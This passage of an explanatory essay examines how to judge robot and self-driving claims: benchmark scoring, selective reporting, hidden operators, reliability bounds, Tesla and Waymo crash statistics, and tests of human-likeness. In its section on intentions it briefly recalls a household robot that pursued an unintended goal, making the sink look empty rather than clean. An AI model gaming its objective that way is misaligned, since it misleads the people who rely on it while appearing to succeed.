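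As Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, explain, a run is a full success only if it meets every condition in the task's goal. Otherwise it gets partial credit. Some goals can be met in more than one way, in which case the score, called Q, uses whichever version the robot came closest to:

$$Q = \max_j \frac{\text{conditions met in version } j}{\text{all conditions in version } j}$$

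If the goal is to put five books in a box and the robot packs four, Q is 0.8 but the run is not a full success. The organisers average Q over the runs of each task and then over the tasks.

The official results of the hidden tests appear in He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, a report by the team that came second:

| Team | Tasks | Average Q | Full success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
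| Robot Learning Collective (2025 winner) | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star (2026 winner) | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (2026, second) | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber (2026, third) | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The winning robot's Q was 0.683, but it fully succeeded in only 48.2% of runs, because Q also gives credit for partly finished chores. In the runs that were not full successes, its average Q was (0.683 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482), or about 0.39. Partial completion is more useful for some chores than for others. Putting four books out of five in the box is most of the job, whereas a dinner that meets every condition except being cooked is useless.

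The 2025 and 2026 results are not directly comparable, because half the 2026 tasks are new and the time limit is tighter. But He and colleagues also report results on the 50 tasks that appeared in both years. Their system fully completed 38.1% of runs on the public versions of those tasks, more than three times the 2025 winner's 11.2%, despite having less time.

Some of the latest gains come from general-purpose language models. Larchenko and colleagues, who won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks. Its average Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the controller they had trained. They chose those tasks because Astra had done better on them in their trials, so the gap would be smaller over all 100. He and colleagues cite another team that used Astra for all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, and reported a 37% success rate.

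### Time, attempts and help in the BEHAVIOR results

Robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge get one and a half times as long as people took on average in the recordings. This limit counts simulated time, which stands still while the robot's computer works out what to do next. The computer may use an average of one second per step, and the simulation has 30 steps per second, so the computer can be 30 times too slow for real life and the robot can still finish on time. The longest task allows about 22 minutes of simulated time, for which the computer may take nearly 11 hours. A single reply may take up to ten minutes.

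The team that ran Astra on all 100 tasks needed more than 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation. That pace is acceptable for studying what a model can work out, but the results don't show that the model could cook dinner on time. In the terms used earlier, these tests are embodied but not physically situated.

The number of attempts can change a result even more. The rules forbid teams from running the same test repeatedly and submitting the best result. The system from He and colleagues succeeded in 40.9% of runs on the public tests, averaged over three rounds. When they picked the best result for each test from all their past evaluations, the figure rose to 79.5%. They describe this as an optimistic upper bound, not the performance of one system.

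Allowing three attempts instead of one can nearly double a robot's success rate. If a robot succeeds 40.9% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

A company that filmed every attempt and published only the successes could show a robot completing four in five of these tests when it normally completes two in five. In practice, this would take more than three attempts per test, because some tests are much harder than others.

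Robots may also get a lot of practice or help before the scored run. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), AI agents practised each of six BEHAVIOR tasks for 128 episodes, with pictures of someone completing the task, before the scored attempts. In *RoboHarness* (2026), a person wrote instructions for each task, including a procedure for doing it. Both are reasonable ways to build a robot, but a robot that needs a written procedure for every chore is less useful than one that doesn't, even if they get the same score.

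Q does not measure damage either, unless the goal mentions it. A robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the bookshelf can still get a full score for the books. Other researchers have built separate benchmarks for safety.

### Comparing two robots blind

Partial credit treats all successful runs as equal, but a person watching may clearly prefer one. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to compare pairs of policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The evaluators chose their own rooms and tasks, but all used the same type of robot arm on a movable table. For each comparison, they ran two policies one after the other from nearly the same starting position, without knowing which policies they were. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why.

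Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Their preferences therefore included information that was not reflected in the scores.

To turn preferences into a ranking, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ. The probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B depends on the difference:

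$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If the strengths are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A is stronger by 1, it is about 73%. The basic model assumes that every comparison happens under the same conditions. But one evaluator may ask a robot to put a block in a bowl while another asks it to fold a towel, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for how hard each type of task is and how well each policy suits it.

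Evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, giving 4,284 runs in all. The policies' average progress scores across all runs served as the "true" ranking. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons matched it better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

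This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the true ranking and the pairwise ranking come from the same tasks, while the conventional test used different ones. The basic argument is still convincing, because a policy meant for many rooms should be tested in many, and 17 fixed tasks can easily suit one policy by accident.

*RoboColosseum* (2026) points out that letting evaluators choose the task makes it hard to vary one factor at a time, such as the position of a cup. A buyer also can't learn from a ranking whether the best policy is good enough, because a bad policy can rank first if the others are worse.

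### How well does simulation predict reality?

Researchers use simulation mainly because it is fast and repeatable. The coffee robot's developers estimate that 1,000 BEHAVIOR runs would take about 1,275 hours one after another, but they completed them in 18.1 hours on eight graphics processors. Every policy can start from exactly the same position, and broken objects don't have to be replaced.

A simulator can predict which robot will perform best without accurately predicting any robot's success rate. Suppose three robots succeed in 60%, 40% and 35% of real trials, and in 90%, 70% and 75% of simulated ones. The simulator correctly ranks the first robot best but reverses the order of the other two, whose real success rates differ by only five points. An engineer could use these results to choose a design, but the 90% figure would mislead a family about how often the robot works.

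The mean maximum rank violation measures errors in a simulator's ranking of robots. For each robot, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that robot and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these differences across the robots. In the example the three values are 0, 5 and 5 points, so the average is about 3.3. The average is small because the ranking is nearly right, but it doesn't measure the errors in the success rates themselves, and all three rates are at least 30 points too high.

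The evidence on real robots is limited. Atreya and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that simulations sometimes fail to reflect real performance, and that even those designed to be realistic often cover few kinds of task. Sharrock and colleagues ran Butter-Bench on a real robot partly because simulations don't capture social interaction, such as dealing with a customer who has wandered off.

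The policy used in the coffee project averaged 94% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of short two-handed tasks. On 12 real tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials each, it averaged 58%. The tasks were different, so the 36-point difference doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. To measure that gap, researchers would have to run several policies on matching tasks in both and publish the success rates as well as the ranking. But the figures do show that it is risky to treat a simulated score as a forecast of real performance. The BEHAVIOR winner's 48.2% is likewise not the chance that a robot would finish a chore in a real house.

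Small changes can matter even within a simulator. The BEHAVIOR organisers advised teams against using a faster rendering method because it creates visual flaws that the policies may not have seen in training. Moving to somebody's kitchen would be a much larger departure from the training data. The challenge also lets teams train on recordings of every task, so it tests adaptation to a new home much less than the coffee test would.

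### Demonstrations and hidden operators

Demonstrations show what a robot can do at its best, and they have improved quickly. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* had designed a set of challenges that robots beat within months. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. He now says at least six, because useful work in a human space became plausible "even as a demo" much sooner than he expected, but he thinks there is still a long way to go from there.

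eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes household challenges attempted by the company Physical Intelligence. Success in such challenges can depend on the lighting or on a slightly wet sponge, and a gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve will fail however good the program is. A demonstration therefore tests the whole robot in one setting, and only repeated trials in many kitchens can show its average performance.

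A demonstration is also much weaker evidence of autonomy if someone is secretly controlling the robot. In Butter-Bench, the same robot with the same tools succeeded 95% of the time when people controlled it and 40% of the time when the best model did. An undisclosed operator could account for a difference of that size. A person can also take over partway through a task. Larchenko and colleagues designed their policy's controls so that a remote operator can do this smoothly, which is useful in research but could be invisible in an edited video. Fan's test wouldn't reveal a takeover either, because the homeowner sees only the clean house and the dinner.

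Using teleoperation to train a robot is different from using it during a test. The BEHAVIOR teams trained their policies on 20,000 recordings of people operating the robot, but the policies ran without an operator in the scored tests. Readers need to know whether the training recordings came from the room where the test took place.

Anyone who claims that a robot works autonomously should therefore report whether a person steered it, whether someone was standing by to take over, and how often that person took over. They should also count failures, including runs that someone stopped or restarted. For example, a company might report that in 100 consecutive attempts in ten unfamiliar homes, its robot loaded the dishwasher by itself 41 times, loaded it with a remote operator's help 35 times, and failed 24 times. If the company didn't disclose the operator's help, it could advertise a success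 rate of 76%.

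## How much reliability does a pass establish?

Suppose a company discloses everything about its tests, and its robot has loaded the dishwasher 34 times in a row without a failure or any help. A robot that fails fairly often could produce this record by luck. How often the robot might still fail depends on the number of trials.

### What a perfect record rules out

Let p be the probability that the robot fails on any one load. If the loads are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains satisfies:

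$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

For 34 loads, the limit is about 8.4%. A family that runs the dishwasher every evening could still have a failure every twelve days on average. After 1,000 loads, which would take nearly three years, the limit falls to about 0.3%, or roughly one failure a year.

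These are upper limits, so the robot's true failure rate may be much lower. The method gives a limit above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, but that doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular robot's failure rate is below the limit.

One failure in 1,000 loads raises the limit to about 0.47%, and the robot would need nearly 1,600 loads in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to 0.3%. A company that leaves out one bad run can therefore make its evidence look much stronger than it is.

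### When the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, the robot doesn't change, the conditions of use match the test conditions, and someone records every failure.

Thirty-four loads of the same plates in the same kitchen are hardly independent trials. A robot that can handle those plates may succeed every time, so the later loads add little information.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 34 of the 1,000 loads took place in a dark kitchen. The robot's limit is then 0.3% for the whole mix but 8.4% for dark kitchens. If the family starts using the robot only in the dark, the 0.3% limit no longer applies because of this distribution shift.

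A software update changes the robot itself. Waymo updated its whole robotaxi fleet by November 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with lights flashing and stop signs out. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), then opened an inquiry into the update because most of the incidents had happened after it.

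An update to a robot can leave a fault in place or introduce a new one, so strictly the count of successful trials restarts at zero. Engineers may have good reasons to think that a small change won't affect most of the robot's behaviour, but then part of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the trials.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Road deaths are so rare that even a large fleet of self-driving cars would need years to show that it is as safe as human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated the distance required, using the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

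The figure has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require 272 million miles. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million. But the first half of 2025 also had a lower rate (1.05) than the year as a whole.

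A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would probably fail this test. It would be involved in about three deaths over 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of none. Even a car twice as safe would pass only about 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed when some failures occur:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
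| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars are only 5% better than people, showing that they cause fewer deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving.

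The human benchmark also changes. Kalra and Paddock report that the death rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to NHTSA, it rose to 1.38 in 2021 and then fell again. A car that was safer than human drivers in 2021 could therefore be less safe than they are now, even if its own performance has stayed the same.

Injuries are common enough to study much sooner. According to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), Tesla reported no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. The formula gives an upper limit of about 96 injuries per 100 million miles, which is above the 77 reported for human drivers in 2013. The record therefore doesn't yet show, at 95% confidence, that these robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do.

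The comparison is also biased in Tesla's favor. Its robotaxis mostly stay on slow streets, whereas the human figure covers every kind of road. Tesla's total leaves out miles with a safety monitor on board.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before robotaxi developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers software that is allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing that software meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers.

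One possible solution is to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If two versions each fail independently on one input in 10,000, both will fail on only one input in 100 million. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers can't assume independence. Experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, perhaps because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

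Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking instead how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. They found that if you begin with no idea of the failure rate, then after a thousand hours without a failure there is only about an even chance of another thousand.

The same reasoning works for separate trials. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, then after n successes the chance that the next m trials also succeed is:

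$$P = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 34 perfect loads, the robot has a 35/69, or 51%, chance of doing the next 34 perfectly. To be 99% sure of the next 34, the family would first need to see nearly 3,400 perfect loads.

This starting point is arguably too pessimistic for a commercial robot, because no company would sell one that failed 90% of the time. An engineer who knows the design could reasonably start with more confidence, but would have to justify it with evidence other than the trials, as in a safety case.

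### Choosing between two robots

Researchers often compare two policies to see which is better, but they rarely have time for thousands of trials. Suppose policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials (70%) and policy B in 10 of 20 (50%). If the policies were equally good, A would still come out at least this far ahead about one time in six, so this result is only weak evidence that A is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, researchers would need about 70 trials of each policy.

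If testers run 20 trials, check the result and then run a few more because it isn't quite significant, the false-positive rate rises above 5%, since each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a test for comparing two policies that lets researchers check the results during the experiment. The researchers set the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test compares the results so far with a threshold, chosen to keep the total risk of wrongly declaring a winner within the acceptable error rate. The larger the difference between the policies, the sooner the experiment can end.

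This saves a lot of robot time, but like RoboArena's rankings, it can't show whether the better policy is good enough to use.

### A car that passed Fan's test

In December 2025, Jim Fan wrote that version 14 of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), was "perhaps" the first AI he had experienced that passed his Physical Turing Test. He wrote that after pressing a button at the end of a long day, you "couldn't tell if a neural net or a human drove you home". Teslarati's *NVIDIA Director of Robotics* quotes the post but leaves "perhaps" out of its headline.

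A comfortable ride home is evidence of competence, since driving through traffic is hard, but it is very weak evidence of reliability, because bad drivers usually get home too. Human drivers in the US have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock, so a 20-mile commute ends in a reported crash about once in 26,000 trips. If a driver crashed ten times as often, a passenger who rode home with them on 250 working days would have about a 91% chance of seeing no reported crash.

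Fan also had to supervise the car, because Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires the driver to pay attention and be ready to take over. If the driver corrects a mistake in time, the trip ends safely even though the software failed. A count of successes therefore doesn't show how well the software works alone, and the same is true of a household robot with a remote operator standing by.

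### The investigation into poor visibility

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of FSD to an "engineering analysis". NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

FSD relies on cameras, which work poorly in glare, fog or dust. It is supposed to detect when its view is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, that raise concerns about this function. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact.

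The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars with FSD Beta or FSD (Supervised), the older and newer names of the system. NHTSA gives no version numbers. The investigation could include version 14, which belongs to FSD (Supervised), but this doesn't show that version 14 was involved in any of the nine crashes. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, two years before Fan's post. NHTSA opened the earlier stage of the investigation in October 2024 in response to four crashes.

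Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. Tesla has also said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. But in March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that even the updated system might fail to warn drivers.

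Outsiders often can't connect a crash to a software version either. *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* (UA.News, 2026) reports that after a fatal crash in September 2026, Tesla confirmed that either FSD or its simpler Autopilot system had been active, but withheld the software version as confidential. Without the version, outsiders can't calculate separate failure rates for old and new software.

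Even the number of crashes is uncertain, so we cannot assume that every failure is recorded. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported.

The nine crashes suggest that FSD may fail without warning in poor visibility, a condition that could easily not come up on an ordinary drive home. They don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, because NHTSA doesn't say how many miles the cars drove in poor visibility, and people crash in fog too.

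The investigation still appears to be open. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to October 2026 and lists no recall or closure after the March upgrade. It includes a crash on 13 October in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

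If the driver's account is true, the crash also shows how a good impression can reduce safety. After many smooth rides, people may stop paying attention, although the system still depends on them.

NHTSA opened another investigation of FSD in October 2025, over traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation initially covered 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

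The Next Web's *NHTSA says the Tesla Model Y is the first car to pass* (2026) reports that the Model Y met all eight requirements in a different set of NHTSA tests, which cover features such as automatic braking for pedestrians and blind-spot warnings. None of these tests covered FSD, but a buyer who hears that the car "passed NHTSA's driver-assistance tests" could easily think they did.

### Tesla's own safety figures

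Tesla says FSD is much safer than human driving. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, later showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". The second claim is smaller, since 85% fewer crashes would make FSD about seven times safer.

In a letter published in June 2026, the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They made four objections, relying largely on a Reuters investigation.

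Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. If, for example, human drivers had three tow-away crashes for every airbag crash, a Tesla with the same risk as other cars would look three times safer. National figures for airbag crashes exist, and Tesla could have used those instead.

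Tesla also compared its cars with all vehicles on US roads, which are much older on average and lack many modern safety features. Some of the apparent benefit of FSD may therefore come from the cars being newer. A fairer comparison would be between Teslas using FSD and similar Teslas driven by people on the same kinds of road.

The next objection is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over eight seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count the crash against FSD. But the longer window can include crashes that the driver caused after taking over. Publishing the results for both windows would show how much the choice matters.

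Tesla's cars report crashes over a mobile connection, using equipment that a severe crash can destroy. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor connections and damaged equipment can affect what it records.

The first three objections seriously undermine the claim that FSD is seven or ten times safer, because each concerns a choice that could make the system look better than it is. They don't show that FSD is worse than human driving. FSD with an attentive driver could be safer than a driver alone, but Tesla's comparison doesn't show by how much. Even a perfect comparison would apply only to supervised driving, and wouldn't show what would happen if the driver fell asleep.

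### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo has published stronger evidence. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat to correct the software's mistakes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared these cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, using data through January 2025. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

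The human baseline covered the same types of vehicle and road in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo had significantly lower rates than this baseline of crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

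A difference this large is hard to explain by chance, and the baseline counts the same kinds of crash as the Waymo data, which avoids the worst problem with Tesla's comparison. But Waymo's own employees did the study, using mileage supplied by the company. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, as Markey and Blumenthal complain, so outsiders can check the crashes more easily than the miles.

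Human crash rates are uncertain too. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that people fail to report about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes, so the size of the benefit depends on how researchers correct for underreporting. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car, because the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted and many who drive old cars.

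The study also provides little evidence about deaths. At the current US rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the death rate could still be as high as 5.3 per 100 million miles under the formula, almost five times the national average. It is reasonable to expect a car with far fewer serious crashes to kill fewer people too, but this is an inference from the injury data.

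A good average can also hide a rare failure. Waymo's cars had trouble with stopped school buses even though their overall injury rate was low. Cars encounter stopped school buses in only a tiny share of their driving, so repeated mistakes around them hardly affect the average, but any one of those mistakes could kill a child. The results apply only to the software and places in the study, so Waymo's later versions and new cities need their own evidence.

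Together, these data support the claim that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers did in similar places. Passengers' impressions could not support this claim, and testing it did not require anyone to mistake the car for a human driver.

### Driving well and driving like a person

People often roll slowly through stop signs. A car that does the same feels natural to a passenger, while one that always stops completely may feel robotic. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its FSD Beta software could roll through some junctions with stop signs on every side. This human-like behaviour was illegal and could be dangerous.

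A car can also do worse on Fan's test by driving well. A car with sensors on its roof might brake for a cyclist whom the passenger can't yet see, and the passenger may think that no person would have braked there. The car would do better on the test if it braked later. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that human errors cause more than 90% of crashes, so a perfect imitation of human driving would reproduce many of the crashes that self-driving cars are supposed to prevent.

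An experiment on balance found a similar difference without judges. In *Human-Likeness Indicator for Robot Posture Control and Balance*, Lippi, Maurer and Mergner (2022) stood a humanoid robot, Lucy, on a platform that tilted back and forth by up to one degree in total. They scored the robot by comparing its sway at different tilting speeds with the average sway of 38 healthy young people on a similar platform. A lower score meant the robot swayed more like a person.

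The researchers tried five control settings on the robot. The most human-like setting had no active damping at the ankles and scored 2.98. The original setting, which they had carefully tuned to reduce swaying, scored 3.38 but appeared to use the least energy. People seem to stand fairly relaxed, correcting for a tilt slightly less than they could, and the robot became more human-like when it did the same.

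Human-likeness and efficiency didn't always conflict, since the setting with double damping was both the least human-like and the least efficient. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers tested each setting only once, the scores were close together, and energy use was estimated from ankle forces and movements instead of measured directly. Lippi and colleagues sensibly conclude that engineers should measure human-likeness alongside other kinds of performance. Moving like a person may be useful for a robot that helps patients walk, while saving battery may matter more for a warehouse robot.

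## What does a pass show about intentions?

A reliable machine may still have a goal its makers didn't want, like the household robot that was trying to make the sink look empty.

Three questions about such a robot are easy to confuse: whether people think it has intentions, whether supposing that it has goals helps to predict its behaviour, and whether it has the particular goals its makers wanted. Psychologists can answer the first with a questionnaire, but we learn very little from the answer about the robot's goals.

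### Predicting a machine by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. A chemist uses the laws of physics to predict how molecules will behave. A driver expects the brake to slow the car because it was designed to. We usually predict what people will do by working out what they believe and want, then expecting them to act accordingly. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance.

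The stance also works on machines. A family that knows nothing about its robot's motors can still predict that the robot will go round a chair because it "wants" to reach the sink. The prediction can fail if the robot is less competent than the family assumes. In Butter-Bench, a model trying to warn people about the stairs drove the robot down them, which would have been hard to predict from that goal.

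Dennett thought that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them predicts its behaviour well enough. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) more cautiously note that people may treat a robot as if it had mental states even if it has none. Whichever view is right, a successful prediction doesn't show which goal a robot has. "It wants a clean kitchen" and "it wants the sink to look empty" both predict what a household robot does on an ordinary evening.

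### What experiments with iCub measured

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub. Each story came with two explanations, one mechanical (for example, that the robot was adjusting its force to an object's weight) and one mental (for example, that it was pretending to be a gardener). Participants moved a slider towards the explanation that seemed more plausible. On a scale from 0 (mechanical) to 100 (mental), the average was 40.7.

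The researchers point out that this average is significantly above zero, but that is a very low bar, because it could be zero only if everyone pushed the slider to the mechanical end every time. The differences between stories are more informative. Average scores ranged from 10 to 78, so people readily used mental explanations for some stories and hardly ever for others. People also differed from one another, and *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) introduces a test to measure those differences.

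Even a high score doesn't prove that someone believes the robot has a mind, because they may just think that "pretending to be a gardener" describes the picture better. The study also had no human comparison. When the researchers tried one, participants found the task strange, and explanations such as motor calibration sound odd when applied to a person.

*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) compared people's scores before and after they watched three short documentaries beside the robot iCub. For some participants, iCub said hello, made eye contact and reacted to the films with happiness, sadness or awe. For others, it talked about calibrating itself and beeped.

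| Country | Robot's behaviour | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | Human-like | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.9 | 43.0 |

The human-like robot, iCub, did not understand the films. Programmers had timed its reactions to the climax of each one, an actor had recorded its voice, and an experimenter played the greetings remotely. People became more willing to explain iCub's behaviour by its mental states, even though the researchers had changed only its performance. The increase in Singapore was less than half that in Italy. The researchers found no significant effect of nationality, but this doesn't prove that the increase was the same in both countries.

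A smaller change in behaviour had no such effect on average scores. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues, 2021), iCub appeared to play solitaire on a laptop while either copying a person's recorded head and eye movements or repeating a single pattern. The 34 participants saw both versions, and their average scores afterwards were almost identical (43.4 and 43.8). Among the 21 people with the strongest leanings either way, choices did tend to match the behaviour they had just watched, but this analysis left out the other 13. The film-watching robot also spoke to people and showed emotions, so we can't tell which of these differences made it seem more like it had a mind.

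Attributing intentions to a robot may also affect how people perceive its actions. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, had participants watch a clock and report when they or the robot iCub pressed a key. In some blocks of trials, a tone followed a quarter of a second later. On average, participants placed the key press about 15 milliseconds later in those blocks, closer to the tone. For iCub's key presses, the shift was larger among people who had earlier reported being inclined to attribute intentions to robots. iCub pressed the key at random moments, so the differences came from the observers.

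Judging whether a robot acts like a human is different from judging its goals. In the button-pressing experiment by Ciardo and colleagues, participants had to say who was controlling the robot iCub. They were right 50% of the time when the program was in control, according to Inverse. The timing of a button press gives almost no clue to a robot's goals.

With language models, fluent speech may do more than a human shape to make people attribute intentions. De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, argue that people attribute intentions to generative AI because it uses language so well and because they can't see how it produces its answers. The idea is plausible, but it grew partly out of their own experiences and they did not test it. An experiment could test the effect of fluent speech by giving the same robot a fluent voice in some rounds and only beeps in others, while keeping its movements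 the same.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a view on which a machine thinks if people playing Turing's game react to it as a thinker. Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". This view may be right about the word "thinking", but it can't be right about every goal. For example, whether a household robot puts dirty plates in the cupboard when the dishwasher is full doesn't depend on whether the family sees it as a thinker.

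### Block's machine with stored answers

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even perfect behaviour would not guarantee intelligence. His argument would still apply if we distrusted impressions and looked only at behaviour.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and picks again. It repeats this until the hour is over.

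The machine Block imagines has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they don't show how well the person in the middle plays.

The obvious objection is that the table would be too big. Block himself makes a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and about 100 sentences in an hour. That gives:

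$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500} \text{ conversations}$$

The observable universe is commonly estimated to contain 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table would have more entries than that by the sixth sentence. Block also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of possibilities then depends only on the judge's 50 or so sentences, but it is still about 10⁷⁵⁰.

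Stuart Shieber (2015), in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, summarises a more careful calculation, based on how much information can fit in a given space and how fast it can travel. By his estimate, a machine relying on memorised replies could keep going for only a few seconds, too short to count as a real test.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also presents his case as an objection to the claim that behaviour is logically sufficient for having a mind.

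Block and Shieber can both be right. A judge testing a real machine wants to know what probably produced its answers, not how to define intelligence, and she can ignore an explanation that the laws of physics rule out. A long and varied conversation can therefore be good evidence of intelligence without being proof.

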